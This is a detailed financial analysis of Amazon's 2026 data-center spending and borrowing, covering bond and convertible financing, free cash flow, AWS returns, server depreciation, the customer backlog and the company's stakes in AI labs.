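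Amazon may have had other reasons to choose a convertible. Ordinary bond investors had shown less interest in July, and a convertible let Amazon borrow from funds that specialize in convertibles. Companies also normally deduct the cost of capped calls from shareholders' equity, not profit, so Amazon's reported interest cost should be close to 0.75% rather than 4.6%.

Amazon sold these bonds privately to large institutions under a rule that exempts such sales from registration, so it did not use or need the February shelf. It has registered neither the bonds nor any shares it might issue for them. Bank loans don't need registration either. Amazon used the shelf for its March and July sales, which were registered with the SEC and raised about $78 billion.

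Amazon did not tie the $13 billion from its convertible-bond sale to any project, and Second Order by TKN noted that the filing names no data center or chip order. EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026) listed AI infrastructure among the uses, but Amazon's own list uses the broader term "capital expenditures", alongside debt repayment, acquisitions, investments and working capital. The $13 billion would cover about 15 days of capital spending at Amazon's third-quarter pace.

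### Borrowing against hardware

Amazon's bonds are unsecured, meaning that holders have no claim on any particular building or server if Amazon fails to pay. In October, Amazon disclosed a different arrangement that lets it borrow up to $80 billion against hardware it buys. 中财网 compared it to a car loan, in which the car is the security. Amazon can draw on the $80 billion from early 2027 until the third quarter of 2028.

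Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said that Amazon was looking for responsible ways to finance an opportunity of this size and working with partners to balance its cash flow during the expansion. Until then, Amazon had paid for data centers and chips mainly with cash from its businesses and ordinary bonds. Some competitors had already turned to less conventional methods, such as renting chips that investors had bought.

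By October, Amazon was considering something similar, a plan for outside investors to finance $8 billion of Nvidia chips (Duprey, 2026, *Amazon Wants to Move $8 Billion in Nvidia Chips Off Its Books*). Duprey warned that the investors might be underestimating how fast the chips lose value. Amazon would pass some of that risk to them, and would presumably pay for that. Renting the chips instead of buying them could also make Amazon's capital spending look lower in later years.

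Secured borrowing also affects investors who already hold Amazon's bonds. If Amazon failed to pay, the secured lenders could claim the hardware first. The convertible's terms mention this risk. It is remote for a company with Amazon's profits, but bondholders may want a slightly higher interest rate if Amazon borrows the full $80 billion.

### A strong borrower with a shortfall

Amazon is borrowing partly because its operations no longer generate enough cash to cover its capital spending. In the year to September, its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, but its long-term debt rose by about $122 billion, nearly three times the shortfall.

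Some of the rest went into investments that don't count as capital expenditure. In the first quarter, Amazon spent $15.4 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items. It also put a net $5.6 billion into marketable securities, so part of the money it raised that quarter was still available to spend. Comparing debt only with the $200 billion plan would therefore exaggerate how much of the borrowing paid for data centers.

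Amazon could have covered the year's shortfall from its cash and securities. Borrowing early was reasonable, since the rates it paid in March were lower than those in July, and running down its cash before another year of higher spending would be risky. Investors have also been willing to lend to it for 40 or 50 years, which they would not do if they expected trouble soon.

But this explanation works less well for the borrowing after July. Amazon had expected to be finished for the year, but it borrowed twice more within five months. It also offered lenders new terms, first security over its hardware and then a share in any rise in its stock. In November 2025, Amazon listed buying back its own shares as a possible use of the money it borrowed, but it left this off the list for the December 2026 convertible. This smaller change suggests that cash had become more valuable to the company.

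## What did Amazon spend in 2026, and how did the shares respond?

Amazon spent $172.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend about $220 billion over the whole year. Its shares jumped after hours in July, when it raised the plan by $20 billion, but fell in October, when it left the plan unchanged. On December 1, the shares were 18% above their price just before the February announcement.

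### Spending, cash and growth by quarter

The fourth quarter of 2025 is included for comparison.

| Quarter (date of report) | Cash capex | Free cash flow, trailing twelve months | AWS growth | Capex guidance for 2026 | After-hours share move (where available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (February 5) | about $38 billion | $11.2 billion | 24% | about $200 billion | −8% to −11.5% |
| Q1 2026 (April 29) | $43.2 billion | $1.2 billion | 28% | about $200 billion | — |
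| Q2 2026 (July 30) | $53.1 billion | −$7.6 billion | 37% | about $220 billion | more than +9% |
| Q3 2026 (October 29) | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion | 39% | about $220 billion | −5% at first, then more than −7% |

*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reported the July move. For October, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reported the initial 5% fall, and *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reported the larger one. These are evening prices, which can differ a lot from the next day's close, as they did in February.

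The third-quarter capex figure appears in 金融界's *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026) and in 鲍's account of the October call. It also fits Amazon's trailing totals. Amazon's cash capex was $169.0 billion in the year to June and $210.7 billion in the year to September (operating cash flow of $168.3 billion plus the $42.4 billion shortfall). Moving from one period to the other drops the third quarter of 2025, when Amazon spent $34.2 billion according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and adds the third quarter of 2026:

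$210.7 billion − $169.0 billion + $34.2 billion = $75.9 billion

Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice what it had been a year earlier. It rose by $41.7 billion, while operating cash flow rose by only about $6.9 billion. The $34.8 billion difference accounts for the entire fall in trailing free cash flow, from −$7.6 billion to −$42.4 billion.

Operating cash flow had risen more in the second quarter, by $12.9 billion. Timing may explain part of the slowdown. Amazon moved its Prime Day sale from July to June in most large countries, so it would have collected shoppers' money in the second quarter and paid many of its suppliers in the third.

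### Why the plan grew by $20 billion

On the July call, Jassy attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory. He did not say how much of the extra $20 billion was for more capacity, but most of it probably bought the same capacity at a higher price.

Jassy's other answers on the call support this. According to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he said AWS was still on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, the target it had set several quarters earlier. When Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked whether the growth in customer commitments would change the capacity plan, Jassy replied that Amazon had already included those commitments in its capex projections.

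Power is an imperfect measure, since Amazon could have bought more or better servers for the same data centers. But if Amazon had decided to expand faster, Jassy would have had good reason to say so on a call about how strong demand was.

Memory could plausibly account for the full $20 billion increase only if it was a large part of the plan or its price rose very steeply. Amazon had already spent $96.3 billion by the end of June. Under the old plan it would have spent another $103.7 billion in the second half, so the increase raised planned second-half spending by 19%. The next table shows how far memory prices would need to have risen above what Amazon had assumed. The shares of spending in the first column are illustrative.

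| Memory's share of planned second-half capex | Planned spending on memory | Price rise that adds $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.4 billion | 193% |
| 20% | $20.7 billion | 96% |
| 30% | $31.1 billion | 64% |

Every AI server needs a lot of memory, both on the accelerators and alongside the ordinary processors, so a share of 20% or 30% is more plausible than 10%. Jassy said the prices of hard drives and solid-state drives had also risen. If he counted storage as "memory", a smaller price rise would be enough.

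Amazon's first-quarter release, published three months before the company raised the plan, already listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its forecasts (Amazon, 2026).

An increase in the prices Amazon pays is worse for shareholders than an expansion of the same size, because it adds costs without adding anything to rent out. Spread over five years, $20 billion comes to $4 billion a year of depreciation, or 5% of Amazon's operating income in 2025. Whether Amazon can pass that on depends on the customer's contract. Jassy said that existing agreements keep their prices for the full term, while new ones reflect current costs. AWS can raise prices sooner for customers who rent by the hour without a contract.

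The five-year contracts that protect AWS when computing prices fall therefore reduce its returns when component prices rise. If the $100 of servers in the earlier example cost $110 after AWS had fixed its price, the yearly return would drop from about 22% to 18%, and the servers would take 3.1 years to break even instead of 2.9. They would still be a good investment, but less good than they appeared when AWS signed the contract.

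### Why would spending fall in the fourth quarter?

Amazon kept its $220 billion guidance in October, although it had just had by far its most expensive quarter. The guidance leaves:

$220 billion − $172.2 billion = $47.8 billion

That would be 37% less than Amazon spent in the third quarter. If it instead kept up the third-quarter pace, it would spend about $248 billion in 2026.

The most likely explanation is that in the third quarter Amazon paid for a lot of equipment that had arrived earlier. Its unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its second-quarter release (Amazon, 2026). If Amazon paid off that increase in the third quarter, its other capex was $55.3 billion, close to the second quarter's $53.1 billion. Fourth-quarter capex of $48 billion would then be a small decline.

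Cash capex therefore also understated how quickly Amazon was building early in the year. Gross purchases, the unpaid bills and $2.1 billion of finance leases came to about $121 billion of new property and equipment in the first half, a quarter more than cash capex.

Amazon may also have bought memory and other scarce parts before prices rose further. Or it may spend more than $220 billion. In October 2025 it expected to spend about $125 billion that year, which left $35.1 billion for the fourth quarter. It spent about $38.4 billion that quarter, or 9% more. Another 9% overrun would bring spending to about $52 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and about $224 billion for the year, which is close enough to "about $220 billion" that Amazon would have had little reason to change its guidance.

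Lower spending in the fourth quarter would not mean that the build-out was slowing. Finance chief Brian Olsavsky said Amazon would continue to invest heavily in AI, according to 东方财富网's *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (2026), and the company expected its spending to increase significantly in 2027. Amazon would have to average $55 billion a quarter in 2027 just to match $220 billion.

In July, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked whether spending on data center buildings, as opposed to servers, could start to slow in 2027. Jassy answered that customers had reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity and quite a bit of its 2028 capacity, but he did not say that the spending would slow. Amazon starts paying for a data center about two years before it opens, so much of its 2027 spending on buildings will be for capacity that it can't rent out until 2029, after the period covered by the reservations Jassy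 cited.

### Free cash flow against February's forecasts

Amazon's free cash flow for 2026 will probably be worse than analysts forecast in February, mainly because of the July increase. The forecasts from Morgan Stanley (−$17 billion) and Bank of America (−$28 billion) were for the calendar year, while Amazon's figure of −$42.4 billion covers October 2025 to September 2026, so they aren't directly comparable.

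Free cash flow for 2026 can be estimated by taking the figure for the twelve months through September and replacing the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2026. If Amazon spends exactly $220 billion in 2026, this adds $9.3 billion to capex and lowers free cash flow to −$51.7 billion, assuming fourth-quarter operating cash flow doesn't grow. In each of the first three quarters of 2026, operating cash flow was $6.9 billion to $12.9 billion higher than a year earlier. Growth in the same range in the fourth quarter would produce free cash flow of −$39 billion to −$45 billion for 2026.

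| Outcome for 2026 | Free cash flow | Growth needed in fourth-quarter operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's forecast | −$17 billion | $34.7 billion |
| Bank of America's forecast | −$28 billion | $23.7 billion |
| Growth as in the second quarter | −$39 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Growth as in the third quarter | −$45 billion | $6.9 billion |
| No growth | −$52 billion | $0 |

Both banks' forecasts would have been close if Amazon had kept its spending to $200 billion. Subtracting the extra $20 billion from them gives −$37 billion and −$48 billion, and the likely outcome is between the two. The analysts seem to have judged Amazon's operations well, and the forecasts went wrong because memory became more expensive.

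Operating cash flow had grown 29% by September, which kept the gap well below February's worst case of $60.5 billion. In April, Amazon told investors to expect capex to grow faster than revenue for a time (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In the third quarter, capex grew much faster than revenue.

### The share price ten months later

Amazon's shares closed at $262.48 on December 1, up 17.9% from $222.69 just before the February announcement. The size of that gain depends heavily on the starting date.

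| Starting point | Price | Gain by December 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High in early November 2025 | $258.60 | 1.5% |
| February 2, before the nine-day fall | $242.96 | 8.0% |
| February 5, before the announcement | $222.69 | 17.9% |
| February 6, the day after | $210.32 | 24.8% |
| February 13, end of the nine-day fall | $198.79 | 32.0% |

Investors who sold on February 6 and then held cash made a poor trade. For those who bought other shares, the result depends on which ones they chose. To match Amazon's gain from February 5 to December 1, the S&P 500 would have had to rise from 6,798.40 to about 8,013.

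Investors' view of the spending also doesn't explain the whole gain. Amazon's market value rose by about $427 billion between February 5 and December 1. In the first half of the year, the company recorded pre-tax gains of about $70 billion, equal to about a sixth of that rise, mostly on its investments in Anthropic, which are separate from capex. Investors may have already expected some of those gains, or valued the stake differently from Amazon's accountants, but Amazon would probably have been worth less on December 1 without the stake.

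### Why did investors reward more spending in July?

In July, Amazon reported a large improvement in AWS's growth and a fairly small increase in spending. In February and October, the improvement was smaller and the news about spending or cash was worse. The table compares each reported quarter with the one before it.

| | February | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS growth | from 20% to 24% | from 28% to 37% | from 37% to 39% |
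| AWS revenue added since the previous quarter | $2.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Increase in quarterly capex | about $4 billion | $9.8 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Change in trailing free cash flow | −$3.6 billion | −$8.8 billion | −$34.8 billion |
| News about future capex | $52 billion to $55 billion above consensus | $20 billion more in 2026 | significantly more in 2027 |

In February, investors had to trust that the growth would come. By July they could see AWS growing at 37%, so an extra 10% of capex looked like the cost of serving existing customers. Alphabet had raised its plan eight days earlier, which made Amazon's increase less of a shock. Amazon's reason for the increase was the price of memory, which it can't control, so the increase didn't suggest that its managers had lost their discipline.

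The rest of the July report was good too. Amazon had forecast second-quarter operating income of $20 billion to $24 billion and earned $27.5 billion. Olsavsky said that tariff refunds and a revaluation of energy contracts contributed about $1.2 billion of that. Without them, operating income would have been about $26.3 billion, still above the forecast range. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that revenue and operating income also exceeded analysts' forecasts. Earnings per share beat forecasts by a wide margin, but they cautioned against reading much into this because earnings included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic.

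The share-price reaction in October is harder to explain by capex alone, because Amazon didn't raise its plan for the year. AWS also grew 39.3%, beating the roughly 38% that analysts expected. But Bishop (2026) noted in *Amazon earnings preview*, the day before the report, that investors were looking for signs of what Amazon would spend in 2027, and they learned that it would be significantly more. Trailing free cash flow also had its largest quarterly drop of the year. Jassy had told investors in July to expect pressure on free cash flow, so they had reason to expect a drop, but its size may have surprised them.

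Amazon's results and forecasts gave investors more reasons to sell. Earnings were $1.89 a share, against a FactSet consensus of $1.97, and revenue of $201.9 billion was slightly below expectations. Amazon forecast fourth-quarter sales of $240 billion to $247 billion, according to D'Innocenzio, and the midpoint was only 0.3% below the consensus. Its forecast for operating income that quarter, $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion, was also lower than analysts had predicted, according to Herrera.

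Advertising revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 26% in the second, partly because the earlier Prime Day moved sales and related advertising into June. Combining the two quarters removes most of that effect and gives growth of about 19%. That is still slower than the first quarter's 22%, so investors were probably right to see some real weakness. The slowdown matters for the spending plan because advertising and the stores help pay for AWS's data centers until they can pay for themselves.

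Weak current profit can't have caused the October fall in Amazon's shares. Third-quarter operating income was $28.1 billion, above Amazon's own forecast of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion. The shares had risen in July after Amazon also beat its profit forecast.

Investors' mood had also changed. Alphabet again reported the evening before Amazon. Its shares had barely fallen in February, but this time they plunged after it reported slower growth than analysts expected and a larger outflow of cash. Investors who had just sold Alphabet over its cash outflow were unlikely to be patient with Amazon, which was also spending more cash than it brought in.

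## Is the spending earning a return?

Amazon's spending is probably earning a return, but it's too early to tell how good it is. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's operating profit was running about $21 billion a year higher than in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is 10% of the $211 billion that Amazon as a whole spent on capital assets in the year to September. Other reasonable calculations give 7% to 22%. Customers have also committed to buy $578 billion of future services from AWS, although much of that probably depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers that Amazon has invested in.

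### Why the accounts can't settle it yet

In February, Amazon said it expected a strong long-term return on invested capital. But for the 2026 spending, neither the extra profit nor the capital that produced it is clear yet.

AWS pays for capacity months or years before it can bill customers for it, so much of what Amazon spent in 2026 had brought in little or no revenue by September. A half-built data center already counts as capital, which makes the return look too low. But Amazon doesn't start depreciating the data center until it opens. The full yearly charge then begins, even if customers aren't using all the capacity, so today's profit margins may not last.

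This delay is already visible in Amazon's second-quarter accounts. The value of its property and equipment rose 25% in the first half of 2026, from $357.0 billion to $446.0 billion. Depreciation and similar charges were only 7% higher than in the previous six months. (Those charges also include the cost of video and music rights, so the comparison is approximate.)

Dividing Amazon's operating income by the value of its property and equipment gives a crude company-wide return. It was 27% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 21% in the year to June 2026. Lawsuits, severance and other special charges account for up to two percentage points of the fall. Unfinished assets account for some of the rest, but it's impossible to tell how much, and a poor return on finished assets would also lower the ratio.

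Amazon also doesn't report its profit from AI, but it says AWS's AI services had an annual revenue run rate of more than $25 billion in the second quarter, about 15% of AWS's total. At AWS's average margin, that would produce roughly $10 billion of operating profit a year. Amazon was probably spending at least $70 billion a year on AI capacity, so $10 billion would be a modest return if all that capacity were already in use.

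Jassy said in July that AI's margins and returns were slightly ahead of those of AWS's older services at the same stage, according to Statementdog's transcript. But Amazon didn't publish AWS's profit in its early years, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

### A rough estimate from AWS's profit

AWS's total profit is the best available substitute. The table uses figures from Amazon's second-quarter release and Amazon's third-quarter release.

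| Quarter | AWS revenue | AWS operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | $11.4 billion | 34.6% |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | $12.5 billion | 35.0% |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | $14.2 billion | 37.7% |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | $16.6 billion | 39.4% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 38.7% |

The simplest estimate turns the increase since the fourth quarter of 2025 into a yearly figure and compares it with a year of cash capex:

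($17.8 billion − $12.5 billion) × 4 = about $21 billion

$21 billion ÷ $211 billion = about 10%

Amazon's tax rate in the first half of 2026 was 23%, which would reduce the return to about 8%. That would be acceptable but not strong, because Amazon paid 5.3% on the ten-year bonds it sold in July and shareholders normally expect to earn more than bondholders.

The 10% figure is probably too low. The $211 billion includes warehouses, robots and other spending outside AWS, while the $21 billion covers only AWS's profit. Much of the money went on capacity that wasn't yet in use, and some replaced old servers, which preserves existing profit instead of adding to it. The profit increase also covers only three quarters of growth, while the spending covers four.

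Other biases make the estimate too high. Some of the extra profit came from data centers and servers that Amazon paid for before October 2025. Cash capex also leaves out unpaid bills for equipment, which grew by $29.3 billion in the year to June.

Part of the profit increase may have little to do with new capacity. AWS's margin rose by almost four percentage points between the two quarters, and in July finance chief Brian Olsavsky attributed its profitability to efficiency gains, better use of existing capacity and control of fixed costs. AWS might have made many of those improvements without spending $211 billion. Its margin had also been similarly high before, at 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025.

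The next table shows how much the result depends on these choices. It uses 68% for AWS's share of spending, which was the segment's share of Amazon's new property and equipment in 2025.

| Yearly increase in AWS profit | Capital spending used | Return before tax |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion (if the margin had stayed at 35%) | $211 billion (all of Amazon, year to September 2026) | 7% |
| $21 billion (since Q4 2025) | $211 billion (all of Amazon, year to September 2026) | 10% |
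| $21 billion (since Q4 2025) | $143 billion (AWS's estimated share) | 15% |
| $25 billion (since Q3 2025) | $116 billion (all of Amazon, year to September 2025) | 22% |

The last row assumes that spending takes a year to produce profit. This is closer to how AWS works, but it may overstate the return because it ignores servers that AWS bought and started using within the past year. The actual return on the finished capacity is probably in the upper half of the table, but that doesn't show what the unfinished capacity will earn.

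Any estimate that multiplies a quarter's profit by four also multiplies the one-off items in that profit. AWS's profit in the second quarter included most of a $600 million gain on energy contracts. Every quarter, Amazon has to revalue the contracts it accounts for as derivatives, and a rise in their value increases reported operating income without bringing in any cash.

That gain doesn't affect the estimates above, because they don't use the second quarter. Using that quarter as the endpoint would have added up to $2.4 billion to the yearly profit increase. Amazon's forecast for the third quarter assumed no further gain or loss of this kind. Olsavsky's figures imply that AWS's margin was about 38.1% without the second-quarter gain, so the apparent decline to 38.7% in the third quarter was probably a small improvement.

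AWS's total run rate rose by about $45 billion in the year to June. AI must have contributed roughly $13 billion to $25 billion of that, since AI revenue at least doubled to a little over $25 billion. The rest came from ordinary cloud services. If AI also creates much of the demand for those services, as Jassy argues, the return on AI spending is higher than AI revenue alone would suggest.

The returns outside AWS are even harder to measure. Jassy wrote in his April letter that Amazon could do well for a long time without investing so much in robotics, rural delivery and satellites, but he was confident that these investments would earn a good return. Operating income in North America rose by about $10 billion in the year to September, to $37.6 billion. But about a quarter of that increase arose because a $2.5 billion legal settlement had lowered income in 2025, and advertising, prices and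 delivery costs also affect the total. Amazon Leo, the satellite business, was still adding to costs.

### How long will the servers last?

Depreciation has a large effect on AWS's reported profit, and it depends on Amazon's own estimate of how long its equipment will be useful. At the start of 2024, Amazon extended the estimate for its servers from five years to six. A year later it went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment. In its annual report, Amazon attributed the shorter estimate to the faster pace of technological change, particularly in AI.

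The 2025 change added $1.4 billion to depreciation that year, or about 3% of AWS's operating income. At the same time, Amazon lengthened the estimated life of some heavy equipment, which includes machinery that supports its data centers, from ten years to as much as thirteen. This would have offset some of the increase.

The effect of such changes grows with the amount of equipment. Suppose Amazon buys $150 billion of servers and networking equipment:

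| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Difference from five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $50 billion | $20 billion more |
| 4 years | $37.5 billion | $7.5 billion more |
| 5 years | $30 billion | — |
| 6 years | $25 billion | $5 billion less |

AWS earned about $61 billion of operating income in the year to September 2026. Depreciating $150 billion of spending over six years instead of five would raise that profit by about 8%, while depreciating it over three would reduce it by a third. The cash cost is the same in every case. A longer estimate of useful life moves the expense into later years, so it can make a new investment look better than it is.

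For tax purposes, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately since January 2025. At the 21% federal rate, $100 of servers saves $21 of tax in the first year instead of $4.20 a year for five years. The total saving is the same, but getting it early slightly raises the return on the investment and helps Amazon's cash flow while it is building.

#### The case for shorter lives

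A chip that still works may not be worth running. The usual reason is falling prices for old chips, but a shortage of electricity can have the same effect even if prices hold up, because an old server takes up power that a better one could use.

In the earlier example, $100 of servers bring in $50 a year and cost $15 to run, leaving $35. If new servers also cost $100 and used the same power but did twice the work, they would bring in $100 a year at unchanged prices. After $15 of running costs and $20 for a fifth of the purchase price, they would leave $65. AWS would be better off replacing the old servers, even though they were still making money. If the price of computing fell by half, the old servers would leave $10 a year and the new ones $15, so AWS would still be better off replacing them.

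A poor investment of this kind might never lead to a large write-down. Under the accounting policy in its annual report, Amazon writes down equipment only if the total cash it expects from the equipment, with no discount for the delay in receiving it, is less than the equipment's remaining value in the accounts. Servers with $60 left to depreciate would pass this test if Amazon expected them to bring in $61 over several years, even though they would earn almost nothing.

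#### Old chips still sell out

The usual reply is that customers keep renting older chips. AWS had largely sold out of Trainium2 even after Trainium3 began shipping. In October, Jassy said of AWS's new capacity that customers were "gobbling it up", D'Innocenzio reported. When new chips are this scarce, AWS has little reason to throw old ones away, because it makes more money by putting the new chips in new buildings and running both.

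Most of AWS's new AI capacity is also under contract for at least five years. Provided the customers pay, this is good evidence that five years is a reasonable estimate of those servers' useful life. It doesn't support a six-year estimate, under which $25 billion of the $150 billion in the example would be depreciated in the sixth year.

Trainium2 has sold out, but the chip is still fairly new, so its sales show that customers want it early in its life, not that they will still want it in its fifth year. While chips are scarce, it is also unclear how far the price of older ones would fall if customers had a choice. Amazon's return to a five-year useful life for some equipment therefore looks sensible, and a further cut is possible once chips are easier to get.

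### The backlog and its two biggest names

AWS's backlog has more than doubled since the plan was announced. The September figure comes from 鲍's account of the October call.

| Date | Backlog | Backlog divided by AWS's yearly run rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $244 billion | 1.7 years |
| June 30, 2026 | $496 billion | 2.9 years |
| September 30, 2026 | $578 billion | 3.1 years |

The backlog grew by $82 billion in the third quarter even as AWS delivered on some older contracts, so AWS must have signed more than $82 billion of new business. This is strong evidence that customers want the capacity, but the backlog measures future revenue, not profit. AWS still has to build much of the capacity, and it agreed to some of the prices before memory became more expensive.

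OpenAI's commitment of over $100 billion is the largest that Amazon has named. Amazon says OpenAI is due to start using Trainium only in 2027, so AWS has probably delivered little of the commitment. If so, it makes up at least 17% of the September backlog. If Anthropic's commitment, for up to 5 gigawatts, is worth as much as OpenAI's, the two companies account for more than a third of the backlog.

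Other customers' contracts have probably grown as well. Unless OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $334 billion of the September backlog, or 58%, the rest of it is at least as large as the whole December total. In the third quarter AWS also signed agreements with Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Oracle and Verizon. But some of these companies are betting heavily on AI too, so having more customers spreads the risk less than it seems to.

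If one of the labs couldn't pay, AWS could try to rent the capacity to someone else, which would be easy during a shortage. But a leading AI lab would most likely run out of money because demand for AI, or investors' willingness to fund it, had fallen generally, and then AWS would have trouble finding another customer. Trainium could make finding one harder, because customers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips would need to adapt it.

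### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025, all of it through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. By then, Amazon valued its notes and shares at $60.6 billion, more than seven times what it had paid.

The stake gained much more in 2026. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mainly from Anthropic, so its net income of $62.6 billion was more than twice its operating income. Another $42.0 billion after tax, probably also mostly from Anthropic, went directly into shareholders' equity because of how Amazon accounts for the notes.

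These gains don't belong in the return on capex, because Amazon made them by buying a stake in another company and would have made them without building any data centers. They are also changes in estimated value, not cash. Dividing the $53.4 billion of gains by the $169.0 billion of cash capex in the year to June would add a meaningless 32 percentage points to the return. Operating income excludes the gains, so they don't affect the estimates based on AWS's profit.

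Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, it spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier. That total probably includes most of its new investment in the two labs, along with unrelated deals.

#### Why critics call the demand circular

Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on AWS. AWS reports $10 billion of revenue and, at its recent margin, almost $4 billion of operating profit, though no money has come in from outside the two companies. The revenue helps Amazon justify more data centers, and the lab's larger computing budget may help it raise money at a higher valuation, which gives Amazon a gain on its stake.

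The arrangement also improves free cash flow. The lab's payments add to Amazon's operating cash flow, but Amazon doesn't subtract its original investment because it isn't capex. Subtracting all acquisitions and investments of this type, which free cash flow leaves out, would have lowered the figure for the year to June from −$7.6 billion to −$49.6 billion. The lower figure is too harsh a measure of circular spending, because some of the money went to other companies and Amazon received valuable assets for it.

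The objection is weaker if the labs earn enough from their own customers. Each lab's reported revenue, nearly $30 billion a year by April, was far more than the $8.0 billion Amazon had put into Anthropic over more than two years, so Amazon's money can't explain most of their demand. But the labs have committed to spend much more than they have in the past, and they'll need rapid growth or new investors to do it. If they fall short, Amazon could lose revenue while its stakes in them fall in value.

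### Are other companies using it?

Demand from ordinary companies would best answer the circularity objection, because it brings in outside money. Much of the evidence comes from Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models from many developers. Amazon said in October that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. Bedrock's customers spent more in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined.

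Bedrock's total use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process), grew even faster, by nearly 17 times. If spending by all customers grew about as fast as the Fortune 500's, average revenue per token fell by almost 60%. Customers may have moved to cheaper models, or prices may have dropped. Either way, AWS needs very rapid growth in use to produce more moderate growth in revenue.

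According to Millward, Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the service that rents out AWS's basic computing power. The forecast is hard to judge because Amazon hasn't given Bedrock's revenue. 鲍 reported that Bedrock was AWS's fastest-growing service ever to reach several billion dollars, but $5 billion a year, for example, would be less than 3% of AWS's run rate.

Many of these companies use Bedrock to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Their spending shows that Amazon's own money doesn't account for all the demand, but AWS still depends on both labs to keep making models that people want. Jassy expects six to eight models to become good enough for at least 95% of tasks within two or three years, which would reduce that dependence.

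Jassy also said in July that 85% of the world's spending on information technology was still outside the cloud. That leaves AWS plenty of room to grow, though it's unclear how much of that spending AWS will win, or at what price.

### What would 40% growth require?

In October, Jassy projected that AWS's revenue would grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The base for that projection is AWS's 2026 revenue, which will be about $176 billion if AWS also grows 40% in the fourth quarter.

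| Year | AWS revenue | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $129 billion | 20% | $21 billion |
| 2026 (estimate) | $176 billion | 36% | $47 billion |
| 2027 (at 40% growth) | $246 billion | 40% | $70 billion |
| 2028 (at 40% growth) | $344 billion | 40% | $98 billion |

(The earlier figure of $361 billion is the run rate that AWS would reach in the third quarter of 2028, not its revenue for that year.)

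Growth of 40% a year is equal to 8.8% a quarter. AWS grew 8.9% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, so it would have to keep up its current pace for more than two years. Its quarterly revenue rose by $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and by the end of 2028 it would have to rise by almost $8 billion each quarter to keep growing at that rate.

Amazon's plan for adding power capacity is consistent with the projection for 2027. If capacity doubles between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, it will grow by 41% a year. AWS's sales should grow at about the same rate if it earns the same revenue per gigawatt. For 2028, AWS would need to keep adding capacity just as quickly, which helps explain why Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

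If AWS delivered its $578 billion backlog of existing contracts evenly over five years, it would bring in about $116 billion a year. That would cover 47% of the revenue projected for 2027 but only 34% for 2028. The rest would have to come from new contracts, renewals and customers who pay as they go. AWS already has many of these pay-as-you-go customers, so the gap isn't alarming.

Reaching $344 billion wouldn't guarantee a good return either, because the return also depends on AWS's margin. If Amazon's total capex stayed at $220 billion a year and AWS kept its 2025 share, AWS would receive about $450 billion from 2026 to 2028. Amazon expects to spend more, so the next table assumes $500 billion and compares it with the increase in AWS's operating income from $45.6 billion in 2025.

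| AWS margin in 2028 | Operating income in 2028 | Increase from 2025 | Return before tax on $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.7% (as in Q3 2026) | $133 billion | $88 billion | 18% |
| 30% | $103 billion | $58 billion | 12% |
| 25% | $86 billion | $40 billion | 8% |
| 20% | $69 billion | $23 billion | 5% |

These estimates somewhat understate the returns, because some of the spending in 2028 will be for capacity that opens later. Still, they show that AWS could meet Jassy's growth target and earn anything from an excellent return to a poor one. At a 25% margin, the return after tax would be about 6%, slightly more than the interest rate on Amazon's ten-year bonds. AWS's margin could fall that far if depreciation rises to match the spending while competition pushes prices down.
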